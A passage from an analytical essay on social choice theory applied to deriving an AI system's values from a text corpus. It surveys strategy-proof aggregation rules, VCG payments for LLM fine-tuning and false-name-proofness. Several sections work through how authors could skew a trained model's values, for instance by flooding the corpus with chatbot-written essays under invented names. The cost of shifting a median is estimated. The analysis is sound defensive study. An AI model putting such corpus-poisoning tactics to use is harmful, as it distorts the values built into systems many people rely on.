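A manipulable rule might still be acceptable if lying gained authors very little. Lederer's incentive ratio is the largest factor by which any author, in any profile, can by lying multiply the number of pairs on which the output agrees with her. A strategy-proof rule has a ratio of 1. In the example with five authors, the liar increased that number from two to three, a factor of 1.5, but the factor can be much larger in other profiles.

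| Rule | How it orders the principles | Incentive ratio for m ≥ 4 principles | For ten principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional scoring rules, such as the Borda count | By points for each place in each ranking | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Kemeny rule | By the smallest total distance to the authors' rankings | Between m(m−1)/2 − m and m(m−1)/2 | Between 35 and 45 |
| Minimal Compromise rule | By the worst place any author gives each principle | m − 2 | 8 |

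An unlimited ratio means that an author who disagrees with the output on every pair can sometimes win at least one by misreporting, since a gain from zero pairs to one is infinite as a ratio. That gain can be small, but Lederer shows that under the Borda count such an author can sometimes go from zero to roughly m²/4 pairs among m principles, or about 25 of the 45 pairs among ten.

The Minimal Compromise rule has the lowest ratio in the table, and no other rule that respects unanimity and scores principles by how often authors rank them in each place can have a lower one. Yet it would be nearly useless for a corpus, because once each principle has at least one author who ranks it last, all of them tie and the tie-break determines the entire output. An adversarial author could also send any principle to the bottom group with a single text.

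All these results assume that authors count pairs. But an author may care more about the top of the ranking, where a system would presumably look first when principles conflict. If she cares only about the top principle, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again. Lederer leaves open whether some weighting between these extremes would allow an attractive strategy-proof rule.

### Sets of acceptable values

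A system could also output a set of acceptable principles without ordering them. Whether an author gains from a lie then depends on how she compares sets. An optimist compares them by their best members, and a pessimist by their worst.

The Duggan–Schwartz theorem, from a 1992 paper by John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz, assumes at least three principles, each of which is the sole output for some profile. If neither optimists nor pessimists can ever gain by lying, then some author is a weak dictator, meaning their first choice is always in the output.

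*Two statements of the Duggan-Schwartz theorem* (Ianovski, 2016) traces this formulation to Alan Taylor and proves it equivalent to the original. In the original, each author assigns probabilities to the members of a set, giving the best and the worst some chance, and compares expected utilities. If an author gives the best and worst members a probability of one half each, a lie can raise her expected utility only by improving one of them. Conversely, if a lie improves either one, some utility function consistent with her ranking makes that improvement outweigh any losses.

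In the earlier example, four authors ranked the principles A, B, C, four ranked them B, A, C, and the ninth ranked them C, B, A. Suppose the system outputs every principle tied for the most first places. If everyone reports sincerely, it outputs A and B. If the ninth author instead puts B first, it outputs only B. She would prefer this if she is a pessimist, because it excludes A, her last choice.

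Weak dictators are less objectionable than dictators because there can be many of them. A system could output every principle that at least one author ranks first, which makes every author a weak dictator and treats them all equally. No optimist or pessimist can gain by lying, because telling the truth puts her favourite in the set, and she cannot remove principles that others put there. But the set excludes almost nothing. It contains all three principles in the example, and for a corpus drawn from the internet it would include some that nearly everyone finds monstrous.

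A more selective rule might output the Condorcet winner, the principle that beats every other in a pairwise majority vote, whenever there is one. *Condorcet's Principle and the Preference Reversal Paradox* (2017) notes that such a rule can't have a weak dictator. The Duggan–Schwartz theorem therefore implies that optimists or pessimists can manipulate it.

If the output must always contain several principles, like a constitution with a fixed number of articles, the theorem doesn't apply, because no principle can win alone. Ianovski and Wilson (2016), in *Manipulability of consular election rules*, studied rules that elect exactly two candidates, like the consuls of ancient Rome. They proved that a strategy-proof rule of this kind must have a dictator unless it amounts to two single-winner rules that never pick the same candidate. They suspect something similar holds for larger committees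 but have no proof.

Even a good set may only postpone the problem. If the system eventually has to act on one member, the rule and the method for picking that member together form a single-winner rule. Gibbard's original theorem applies to this combined rule unless the choice is random.

### Linked judgments

A description of values could also consist of judgments on many questions. The system could take a majority vote on each, but accepting some claims commits one to accepting others. Suppose three authors agree that a ban on cages for hens is right if and only if caged hens suffer and their suffering matters more than cheap eggs.

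| | Caged hens suffer | Their suffering matters more than cheap eggs | Ban cages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Author 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Author 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each author's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for a ban while a majority rejects the ban itself. One fix is premise-based voting, which takes a majority vote on each reason and derives the conclusion from the results. The system then supports a ban. But author 2 can prevent this by denying that caged hens suffer, even though she believes they do.

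Dietrich and List found in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007) that premise-based voting is strategy-proof only for people who care about the reasons rather than the outcome. Voting directly on the conclusion is less vulnerable to strategic voting, but an earlier version of the article (2005) points out that it leaves the judgments incomplete. An AI system told only that people oppose a ban on hen cages could infer little about their views on pigs. If everybody cares only about the outcome, the two methods lead to the same judgments in equilibrium. In the example, both opponents of the ban would deny both reasons for it.

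The 2007 article also proves an impossibility theorem similar to Gibbard and Satterthwaite's. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2026) extends this work to quantities. In its example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker at €116,000, €87,000 and €106,000, and its workforce at 25, 39 and 26 million. Each multiplies the two figures to estimate GDP. The median estimates of output per worker and workforce imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. Taking averages also gives inconsistent results. A system that estimates how likely shrimp are to feel pain, how bad the pain would be and how much concern shrimp deserve overall could produce inconsistent estimates in the same way.

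In the 2026 paper, an author can manipulate a judgment if the output differs from her view and she can move it closer by misreporting her view on any question. To prevent this, a rule must settle each question using only the authors' answers to that question, because otherwise someone could sometimes influence one answer by lying about another. The rule also must not change an answer because one more author comes to agree with it. Averaging violates this second condition.

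In both examples, at least three judgments can conflict as a group even though any smaller selection of them is compatible. Dietrich and List prove that in such cases no non-manipulable rule can simultaneously accept every combination of consistent authors, always give consistent output, treat authors equally, and stay neutral between any two sets of judgments that divide the group. Reporting probabilities instead of verdicts doesn't avoid the problem. Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, prove that outside trivial cases, any non-manipulable rule for probabilities either has a dictator or sometimes overrides a consensus.

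The weak point of these results is their strict definition of manipulation, which counts any movement towards an author's view on a single question, even if she loses more on the others. An author who cares about her views as a whole might not want that trade. Lederer observes that the 2007 theorem requires much more of a rule than strategy-proofness based on Kemeny distance does. For a corpus, though, the strict definition seems reasonable, because the authors most likely to write strategically are often campaigners who care intensely about one question.

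Dietrich and List suggest two ways to keep medians and avoid inconsistency. One is to limit the input to a group of authors in which, for any two, one gives answers at least as high as the other's on every question. The median author is then the same person on every question, and her answers are consistent. Real values seldom fit this pattern.

The other option is to take medians only for basic quantities and calculate the rest. Nobody can manipulate the basic quantities, but the experts can still manipulate the result. The expert who put GDP at €2,900 billion could report a workforce of 27 million instead of 25 million, which would raise the calculated figure from €2,756 billion to €2,862 billion. The designers also have to decide which questions are basic, and moral philosophers have never agreed on that.

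Inconsistency might fade in a very large corpus. Dietrich and List prove that medians converge on the truth, and so become consistent, if people judge independently and each has a less than even chance of guessing too high and a less than even chance of guessing too low. They call these assumptions "very unrealistic", and writers who read and copy one another are not independent. Disagreements about values also may not be errors about a shared truth.

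### Lotteries

In 1977 Gibbard considered rules that output a lottery, which assigns a probability to each principle. Such a rule is strategy-proof if no author can raise her expected utility by lying, for any utility function that fits her ranking.

Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022), in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, restate Gibbard's theorem that every strategy-proof lottery rule is a random mixture of simple strategy-proof rules. Each simple rule either depends on only one author's ranking or can select only from two fixed principles. If the lottery rule must also never select a principle when every author prefers the same alternative to it, only random dictatorships remain, which draw one author with fixed probabilities and adopt her first choice.

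Nobody can manipulate a random dictatorship, because an author's report matters only if the system draws her, and then the truth gets her exactly what she wants. Brandl (2015) notes in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* that only one version treats everyone equally, the one that gives each author the same chance of being drawn. With the nine authors above, A and B each win with probability 4/9, and C wins with probability 1/9. The ninth author has no reason to support B, since doing so would reduce the chance of her favourite, C, from 1/9 to zero and only raise the chance of her second choice, B, from 4/9 to 5/9.

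Random dictatorship is therefore both strategy-proof and fair in advance for any number of principles, which no rule without chance can match. But it can't select a compromise that no author ranks first. Suppose three authors rank four principles A, D, B, C; B, D, C, A; and C, D, A, B. Random dictatorship never selects D, even though everyone ranks it second and it beats each of the others by two votes to one.

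Other strategy-proof lotteries can give D a chance. For example, the system could draw two principles at random and hold a majority vote between them. D wins whenever it is drawn, which is half the time. Brandt and colleagues prove that, with at least three principles and at least three authors, no strategy-proof lottery can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability above 2/m, where m is the number of principles. With a hundred principles, the guarantee is at most 2 per cent.

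With four principles and at least five authors, any strategy-proof rule that guarantees the Condorcet winner at least a one-half chance must sometimes give a chance of at least one third to a principle when there is another that every author prefers. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (Brandt, 2023) shows that choosing the Condorcet winner is strategy-proof if one always exists and the number of authors is odd. To rely on this result, a designer would have to know in advance that the authors' values will always produce such a winner.

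Random dictatorship also wastes most of the evidence, because the system reads an entire corpus and then uses only one person's values. That person may have published only text that reveals little about their values, such as bicycle repair guides. A tiny chance of drawing someone cruel may be tolerable for a minor decision, but it is much harder to accept if a single draw permanently fixes the values of a powerful AI system.

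### Drawing an author or a document

Drawing a random voter is the same as drawing a random ballot because each voter casts one. Authors in a corpus can write different numbers of documents, so it matters which of the two a system draws. Suppose 20,000 authors have written 100,000 documents, and one of them, using chatbots as Silverbook did, has written 5,000. A system that draws a random document picks one of his 5 per cent of the time. A system that draws a random author picks him 0.005 per cent of the time, a thousandth as often.

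If each author's number of documents is fixed, both methods are random dictatorships and nobody gains by misstating their values. But when the system draws documents, an author can gain by publishing more of them, which may be a much easier way to manipulate the result than misstating values.

Drawing authors instead of documents removes this incentive only if the system can tell who wrote what. If the prolific author published each of his 5,000 documents under a different name, the system would count 24,999 authors and draw one of his names 20 per cent of the time. He would have four times as much influence as he would if the system drew documents.

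## Restricted preferences and payments

Random dictatorship works whatever preferences the authors have, but it leaves the result to chance. A designer who knows something about the shape of those preferences can avoid a lottery. For quantities on a single scale, choosing the median is strategy-proof, treats all authors alike and gives a sensible compromise.

### The median on a line

In 1948 Duncan Black studied groups that choose a quantity, such as a tax rate. He thought it reasonable to expect each member to have a favourite value, and to like other values less the further they lie from it. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Under the exact definition in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022), the options stand in a fixed order along a line, and an author prefers option b to option a whenever b lies between a and her favourite.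 She may rank options on opposite sides of her favourite in either order, so if her favourite is 6, she may prefer 3 to 9 or 9 to 3.

The five authors who disagree about the weight of animal welfare fit this description. If the output must be a whole number from 0 to 10, there are almost 40 million possible rankings of the eleven options, and only 1,024 of them are single-peaked. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that authors may hold any of the 40 million rankings, so it doesn't apply here.

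The five authors' honest answers are 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9, and the mean is 4.8. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* that a single voter can move an average anywhere if reports are unlimited. The author at 9, for example, can report 30 and bring the mean to exactly 9. On a scale from 0 to 10, she can still raise it to 5 by reporting 10, and the author at 2 can lower it to 4.4 by reporting 0.

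The median of the five answers is 4. The author at 9 is already above it, so reporting a higher number changes nothing. If she reports less than 4, the median falls, to 3 at the lowest. The author at 2 can only raise the median, which moves it further from 2. The author at 4 has what he wants. So nobody can gain by lying or needs to guess what the others will write.

Groups can't gain by misreporting either. The median rises above 4 only if at least one author whose answer is 4 or less reports a number above 4, and that author ends up worse off. The median also beats every other number in a majority vote, because the authors at 2, 3 and 4 prefer it to anything higher and the authors at 4, 6 and 9 prefer it to anything lower.

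The nine authors who ranked principles A, B and C also have single-peaked preferences, with the principles in that order along the line. Four rank A first, four rank B first and one ranks C first, so the median favourite is B. The ninth author had to lie to get B instead of A when the system counted first places, but under the median rule she gets B by reporting her true ranking.

When the number of authors is even and the system takes the midpoint of the two middle answers, an author can gain by misreporting. If two authors' true answers are 4 and 6, the author at 4 can report 2 and move the output from 5 to 4. El-Mhamdi and colleagues attribute the usual fix to the economist Hervé Moulin, who in effect added a fictitious voter with a fixed answer.

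### Fixed votes as the designer's prior

Moulin showed in 1980 that fixed votes do much more than break ties. Suppose n authors have single-peaked preferences along a known line, and write tᵢ for author i's reported favourite. A rule is strategy-proof, treats authors alike and never selects an output when everyone prefers some other one if and only if it has the form

f = median(t₁, …, tₙ, α₁, …, αₙ₋₁),

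where the designer chooses the numbers α₁ to αₙ₋₁ in advance. Economists call these fixed votes phantom voters. With five authors there are four of them. Two at 0 and two at 10 cancel out and leave the ordinary median, while four at 0 make the output the lowest answer, 2.

Suppose the designer instead adds two votes at 3. The seven numbers are then 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 6 and 9, and their median is 3. (Moulin's formula has two more fixed votes, at 0 and 10, which cancel.) One can read the two votes at 3 as the designer's prior, a view held before reading the corpus. Adding more votes at 3 makes that view harder for the authors to overturn. With four, the output leaves 3 only if all five authors lie on the same side of it. If the rule need not respect unanimous preferences, Moulin's result allows n + 1 fixed votes, which is six here. Putting all six at 3 makes the median 3 regardless of the corpus.

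A prior of two fixed votes has almost no effect when there are a million authors, so a designer who wants to stay equally cautious as the corpus grows has to add fixed votes in proportion. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) makes the link between fixed votes and beliefs more precise in one case. If the designer considers all answers equally likely beforehand and measures each author's loss as the squared distance between that author's answer and the output, the strategy-proof rule with the highest expected welfare spreads the fixed votes evenly along the scale.

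Spacing the fixed votes evenly also addresses a common complaint about the median, that it can ignore a large minority. Suppose three authors answer 0 and two answer 10. The ordinary median is 0, the same as if the two hadn't answered. With fixed votes added at 2, 4, 6 and 8, the median is 4, which is also the mean of the five answers, and still none of the five can gain by lying.

Moulin also described the rules that treat authors unequally. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) states them with one formula:

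f(t) = min over all groups S of max{highest answer in S, β_S}.

Here β_S is a number the designer assigns to group S, and larger groups never get a higher number than the smaller groups they contain. If everybody in S answers β_S or less, the output can't exceed β_S. For the ordinary median of five answers, β_S is 0 for every group of three or more and 10 for every smaller group. The authors who answered 2, 3 and 4 together bring the output down to 4. A designer who thinks people who have worked with hens know more about them could give their groups lower numbers. The designer has to choose a number for each of the 32 groups that five authors can form, without looking at the answers.

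### Several scales at once

A description of human values needs more than one scale. The median rule can be extended by taking the median on each scale separately. This is strategy-proof if authors' preferences are single-peaked on each scale and separable, meaning that what an author wants on one scale doesn't depend on the results on the others.

There are few alternatives to taking the median on each dimension. According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, Kim and Roush proved in 1984 that in two dimensions, every strategy-proof, continuous rule that treats authors alike is a median on each dimension, possibly with fixed votes. A rule is continuous if small changes in reports cause only small changes in the output. A year earlier, Border and Jordan had characterised the strategy-proof rules for the case in which every combination of positions on the scales is a possible output, and these rules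 also use a generalised median on each dimension.

Taking the median on each scale separately can produce a position that nobody finds reasonable. Suppose three authors divide a fixed amount of concern among farm animals, the world's poor and future generations. Each wants to give everything to a different cause, so their answers are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Two of the three answers on each scale are 0, so the medians are (0, 0, 0). The rule allocates no concern to any cause, although all three authors wanted to allocate all of it. The geometric median, which minimises the total distance to the authors' answers, would give a third to each cause, but it is not strategy-proof.

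Majority votes on linked judgments failed in the same way, since each part of the output had support but the whole did not. The budget example is also open to manipulation by groups. If the three authors judge outputs by straight-line distance, each is at distance 1 from (0, 0, 0) but only about 0.82 from an even split. All three would gain by agreeing to report the even split, although none of them can gain alone. The median therefore protects against groups when there is a single line, but not when there are several.

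The result also depends on which scales the designer picks, and this choice can matter as much as what the authors write. If three authors rate concern for farm animals and for wild animals as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), both medians are 0, so neither group gets any concern. If the system instead records the same views as a total and a difference, the totals are 1, 1 and 0, with median 1, and the differences are 1, −1 and 0, with median 0. A total of 1 and a difference of 0 mean (½, ½), so both groups get some concern. Under either version, an author who judges outcomes by their straight-line distance from the author's own ratings cannot gain by lying.

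### From scales to trained models

Training sets a language model's values by adjusting billions of parameters, and it is hard to tell how each one affects anyone's welfare. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by describing a model through its consequences instead of its parameters.

They consider a model that chooses between two answers to each query. Every answer has a list of features, and a person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. For query z, let α_z be the first answer's features minus the second's, and let p_z be the probability that the model picks the first. The model's impact is the average of α_z(p_z − ½) over the queries it will receive in use. A person's welfare, relative to choosing the answers by coin flip, is then the sum over all features of her weight on the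 feature times the model's impact on it.

For example, suppose an assistant receives two equally common questions about food, and the features are benefit to animals and savings for shoppers. On both questions, the first answer is better for animals by 1. It is worse for savings by 1 on one question and equal on the other. A model that gives the first answer 90 per cent of the time on both questions has an impact of 0.4 on animals and −0.2 on savings. Someone who weights animals at 3 and savings at 1 gains 1.0 from this model compared with a coin flip, while someone with the opposite weights loses 0.2.

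The possible impacts form a convex solid with flat faces, symmetrical about zero because a model that reversed every choice would have the opposite impact. Each impact inside the solid results from some setting of the model's parameters, so a designer can choose an impact and then look for a model that produces it.

In this space, strategy-proof rules have a simple description, which Wojtowicz and colleagues adapt from a 1990 paper by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg. The other authors' reports determine a menu of impacts for each author, which she can't change, and the rule always selects her favourite item on it. The median is one such rule. When the other authors answer 2, 3, 4 and 6, the menu for the author at 9 contains the numbers from 3 to 4, and her honest report gets her 4. Under the mean, on a scale from 0 to 10, her menu runs from 3 to 5. She would like 5, but her honest report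 gets her only 4.8. It is hard to find rules that give every author her favourite at once, and nobody has an explicit list of all of them.

Wojtowicz and colleagues identify one large family of strategy-proof rules, in which authors in effect vote on each query. The system reduces each author's report to the answer she prefers, and an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely. These rules are strategy-proof because an author's welfare is a sum with one term per query, and an honest vote is best for every term. The result on one query never changes how much she gains from the result on another. The opponent of the ban on hen cages, by contrast, had a reason to deny that caged hens suffer because he cared about a conclusion that depended on two votes together.

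Random dictatorship belongs to this family. The designer can draw a new person for every query, or train one model whose varying answers have the same expected impact. If the target lies exactly on the surface of the solid, a single model can come arbitrarily close to it but not reach it. Both options remove much of the danger of a single draw. A cruel author with a weight of one in a thousand has a thousandth of the influence on the model's expected impact, rather than a one-in-a-thousand chance of controlling everything.

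The drawback is that votes don't record how strongly people feel. If a few people care intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite, random dictatorship may achieve only an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only a limited welfare loss in four data sets, covering kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, because such extreme cases didn't arise.

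A rule that responds to the strength of people's preferences rewards exaggeration. Companies commonly adjust models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that people choose more consistently when they feel more strongly. Under that assumption, a person always gains by answering as though her preferences were twice as strong, and gains more by answering as though they were three times as strong, so there is no best report. If everyone chose their preferred answer every time, nobody could exaggerate any further. The procedure would then be a strategy-proof vote on each query, provided the mix of queries was the same in training and use. A system that reads essays could imitate this by recording which side an author takes and ignoring how strongly she feels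 about it.

All of this assumes that utilities are weighted sums of known features. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the assumption by adding the square of each feature to the model. The more complicated model was clearly better only on the kidney data, where it predicted 89.1 per cent of held-out choices, compared with 87.8 per cent for the simple one. Even there, a designer who wrongly assumed the simple model would have lost about 1 per cent of total welfare.

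These results are less reassuring than they look. On the other three data sets, people made an average of only 45 to 69 comparisons each, so the complicated model may have failed because it had too little data. On the trolley problems, the simple model predicted 60.1 per cent of choices, while random guessing would get 50 per cent right. The test also can't detect features that both models leave out, and Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only to the extent that the chosen features capture what people care about.

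### Half-measures and dependent scales

These rules suit a corpus only if its disagreements about values have the required shape. Disagreements about many questions of degree probably do. For example, a person who would give animal welfare a weight of 9 will usually prefer 6 to 4, because 6 is closer to 9.

But some people dislike half-measures more than inaction. An author whose ideal weight is 9 might believe that a weight of 4 leads to reassuring labels on egg boxes and delays the end of factory farming, and so might prefer 3 to 4. Under the median, she can get 3 by reporting it. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) points out that Moulin's rules still produce an output when preferences aren't single-peaked, but are no longer strategy-proof.

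The damage is limited if such authors are rare. The median uses only reported favourites, so an author with single-peaked preferences still can't gain by lying, whatever the others prefer. The designer would have far fewer rules to choose from if everybody had a least favourite point on the scale and liked other points more the further they were from it. Elkind and colleagues report that strategy-proof rules for such preferences have at most two possible outputs, the two ends of the scale.

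Other disagreements don't fit on a line. When a group has single-peaked preferences, any three options include at least one that nobody ranks last among the three. If the options are privacy, safety and free expression, and some people rank privacy last, others safety, and others free expression, no ordering of the three along a line fits everyone's preferences.

Separability is plausible when the subjects have little to do with each other. Someone's view of hen cages hardly depends on what the system concludes about copyright. Separability is much less plausible for an AI system's obedience and its reluctance to do harm. Suppose an author wants reluctance at 9, and wants obedience at 8 if reluctance is high but at 2 if it is low. Two other authors report 3 and 9 on obedience, and 3 and 4 on reluctance. If she reports 8 on obedience and 9 on reluctance, the medians are 8 and 4. Reluctance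 is then low, so she does better by reporting 2 on obedience, which lowers that median to 3.

Elkind and colleagues draw their examples of single-peaked preferences from taxes, prices, thermostats and elections, not from moral disagreement, so it remains unclear how far the pattern extends to values. The designer also has to fix the scale in advance, because if the system infers it from the authors' reports, a false report can change it. The same problem arises when a system learns from the corpus which features of an answer matter. The median is therefore a good choice for a single question of degree that the designer can state beforehand, but a description of values contains many questions that don't meet this condition.

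### Charging authors for their influence

Payments restrict preferences in another way. Authors may disagree about everything else, but each would rather pay less. The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the standard scheme, known as VCG. Each person reports what every possible output is worth to them in money, the system picks the output with the highest total, and each person pays for the loss their participation causes the others.

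Suppose a system has to choose between a strict and a lenient rule on hen cages. The strict rule is worth $7 to one author, and the lenient rule is worth $4 to a second and $2 to a third. The strict rule wins by $7 to $6. Without the first author, the lenient rule would have won and the other two would have gained $6, so she pays $6 and keeps a gain of $1. The other two pay nothing, because leaving out either of them wouldn't change the result. If the second author claims that the lenient rule is worth $6 to him, it wins by $8 to $7. But the first author then loses $7 and the third gains $2, so he pays the difference, $5, for a result worth $4 to him.

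In general, author i pays

(highest total value to the others if i were absent) − (value to the others of the chosen output).

Author i's report cannot change the first amount. Her own value minus this payment therefore equals the total value of the output to everybody, less an amount she cannot control. She does best when the system maximises the true total, which it does when she reports truthfully.

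In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to groups that share one language model, such as hospitals in a city. Each group reports its number of members and a reward model, which scores every possible response. The provider then adjusts the language model to maximise the members' total expected score, minus a penalty for departing from the original model.

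Without payments, lying is almost always worthwhile. If a group scores at least two responses differently and gives no response a score of zero, it can do better with some false report than with the truth, whatever the other groups report. Suppose its true scores for three responses are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and scores must add up to 1. The group can shift some of the score from its least favourite response to its favourite. Training then makes the favourite more likely, much as reporting 10 instead of 9 raised the mean.

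Sun and colleagues extended VCG payments to account for the penalty, and proved that no group can then gain by misstating its scores or its size. They also proved that the scheme remains approximately strategy-proof when the reported scores contain errors, which would matter for a corpus because a system that estimates values from essays will make many. In experiments with real language models, they found that groups could gain by misreporting, and that the payments removed the incentive to do so.

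Sun and colleagues mention another proposal for combining preferences in language models, by Paul Duetting and colleagues, in which participants bid for influence over the generated text. It ensures that the output responds to bids in the right direction, but doesn't deal with people who misstate what they want. Other researchers have designed truthful auctions for advertisements in generated text. Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues instead change the learning method, taking a median of statistical estimates. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the result as approximately strategy-proof.

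### Authors who cannot be charged

In Sun and colleagues' scheme, the provider announces the training rule and the prices, the groups send their reports, and the provider then charges them. Most authors in a corpus wrote before anyone announced a rule. The provider can't bill an anonymous forum user, and it has no claim to payment from someone who posted a recipe ten years ago and never agreed to take part.

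This hardly matters for authors who died before AI systems read their work, since they had no reason to write strategically for such systems. The difficult case is an author who writes now for systems that companies will train after her death. She may care a great deal about the result, but no one can charge her after she dies.

Paying authors instead of charging them doesn't solve the problem. A company could add a fixed sum to everyone's VCG payment, large enough that nobody owes money, and honesty would still be the best strategy for a known set of authors. But each author's payment has to depend on how their texts affected the other authors, so the company must still know who wrote what. It must also know how much money each possible output is worth to every author, which it can seldom infer from a novel or a blog post.

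Even if the company could collect the payments, they would be a questionable measure of values. The hens cannot bid, and because VCG does not adjust bids for wealth, a billionaire's slight preference can count for more than a poor farmer's deepest conviction.

Payments are more realistic for participants who have a contract with the company, such as the hospitals in Sun and colleagues' example, paid annotators, or publishers who license their archives. The company knows who they are and can tell them the rules before they report. But it is then running a survey or a market with participants it has chosen, which leaves out most of the people who wrote the corpus.

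## Copies, false names and silence

The median, the VCG payments and the other rules above take the list of participants as given. Voting theory usually does too, with n voters who each submit one report. In a corpus, people decide how many reports to submit. Most submit none, and a few can submit hundreds under different names.

The median of the five answers 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 is 4. The author whose answer is 9 can't raise it by exaggerating, but she can by publishing more essays under invented names. If she adds two essays for 9, there are seven answers and the system outputs 6. If she adds four, it outputs 9.

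The author at 2 can do the same in the other direction. If each adds four essays, the median of the thirteen answers is 4 again. If she adds six and he adds four, the median is 6. The result now depends mostly on which of them can produce more text.

The median of a larger corpus is harder to move, but not by much. Every two extra answers above the median shift it up by one place in the order of authors. With a million authors, 5,000 false names, one for each of Silverbook's novels, would move the median only from the 50th percentile to about the 50.25th. Half a million names would move it to the 75th. At Silverbook's prices, half a million novels would cost a little over a million dollars, and half a million 1,000-word essays roughly $12,000.

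### Three definitions

To describe these tactics exactly, a rule has to give an output for every possible group of authors, not only for a fixed n. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, use three conditions of this kind:

- A rule is false-name-proof in the weak sense if no author ever prefers the output that results when she adds copies of her true report under new names.
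- It is false-name-proof in the strong sense if no author ever gains by adding any reports under new names, whether or not they match her true one.
- It satisfies participation if no author ever prefers the output that would have resulted from her silence.

Most of the literature uses the strong sense. Bonifacio and Fioravanti focus on the weak one because copying takes the least thought. Their example is someone who keeps refreshing a web page and clicking the same option. For a corpus, the strong sense is more relevant, since a chatbot that can write forty copies can just as easily write forty variations. But an impossibility result for the weak sense is more powerful, because it applies even to rules that only have to withstand plain copying.

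The median satisfies participation, because a new answer can only pull the output towards itself. Some other sensible rules do not, including instant runoff, the rule described earlier that eliminates the principle with the fewest first places. Suppose four authors rank three principles A, B, C; three rank them B, A, C; and four rank them C, B, A. If all eleven write, B is eliminated and A beats C by seven to four, which is the worst result for the authors who favour C. If one of those authors withholds her essay, B and C tie for the fewest first places. A tie-break in favour of the earlier letter eliminates C, and B, her second choice, then beats A by six to four.

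### Why a copy can't count

Weak false-name-proofness and participation together imply that adding a copy of a report never changes the output. Bonifacio and Fioravanti give a short proof. Suppose the output is X, and that adding a copy of one author's report under a new name makes it Y. By weak false-name-proofness, she can't prefer Y to X, or she would gain by adding the copy. Now suppose the copy comes from a second person with the same ranking. By participation, he can't prefer X to Y, or he would do better to stay silent. The two rankings are identical and contain no ties, so X and Y must be the same output.

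The argument doesn't depend on which preferences authors might have, so it still holds if their preferences are single-peaked. It applies equally to a false name and to a second author who sincerely agrees with the first. If 999,999 authors hold one ranking and a single author holds another, the output has to be the same as if there were one author on each side, so no rule with both properties can follow a majority.

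The rule also has to ignore who the authors are. A rule that follows a canonical author, and falls back on a default if she has published nothing, satisfies participation but is not false-name-proof, because someone else can publish under her name while she is absent. Bonifacio and Fioravanti give the example of a planner who follows the views a public figure posts on X. If that person has no account, an impostor can open one.

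Only the set of different rankings in the corpus can then affect the output. Three principles can be ranked in six ways, and in a large corpus each ranking probably has at least one supporter. Every corpus that contains all six must produce the same output, however many authors hold each ranking, so the designer has in effect chosen the output before reading anything. Ten principles can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, and some of these rankings may be missing from the corpus, but then an author can change the set by adding a missing one.

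The designer also cannot leave this choice open by treating all principles alike. Suppose each of the six rankings occurs and the output is A. If everyone exchanged the names A and B, the same six rankings would occur, so the output would still be A. But a neutral rule, meaning one that treats all principles alike, would have to switch to B. This is why Bonifacio and Fioravanti find that no neutral rule satisfies both conditions when authors may hold any ranking. In an ordinary election, this kind of conflict arises only in ties, and a tie-break settles it with little harm, but here almost every large corpus counts as a tie.

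Under the strong sense, an author can't gain by lying either. Replacing her honest essay with a false one has the same result as adding the false essay under a new name and then withdrawing the honest one. Neither step helps her, so the replacement doesn't help her. The rule is therefore strategy-proof as well as blind to names, and by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it can't have three or more possible outputs.

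### The rules that survive

Randomized rules can do slightly more. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) identified all the lottery rules that treat authors alike and principles alike, satisfy participation and are false-name-proof in the strong sense. Each one picks a principle at random with some fixed probability. Otherwise it draws two at random and selects the one that every author prefers, or flips a coin if the authors disagree.

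In the earlier example of nine authors, four favoured A, four favoured B and the ninth favoured C. If the system always draws a pair and the ninth author writes nothing, A and B each win half the time and C never wins, because the other eight all prefer both A and B to C. If she writes, at least one author dissents on every pair, and each principle wins a third of the time. Random dictatorship would give C only one chance in nine.

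In a large corpus, somebody will dissent on nearly every pair of principles, so the system will choose at random. An adversarial author can guarantee this with two texts, one ranking the principles in any order and the other reversing it. Nobody can gain from false names under this rule because the reports hardly influence the outcome.

For positions on a scale, Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo (2011), in *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money*, characterised the rules that treat authors alike, never select an output when everyone prefers another, and are false-name-proof in the strong sense. Each of these rules takes the median of the n reports and n − 1 fixed votes, which the designer places at a single point. The output is that point if it lies between the lowest and highest reports, and otherwise the report nearest to it. For the five authors and a fixed point of 5, the output is 5.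 Adding a hundred essays at 9 would also add a hundred fixed votes at 5, so the output would not change. Once a corpus contains one author at each end of the scale, the output is always the designer's point.

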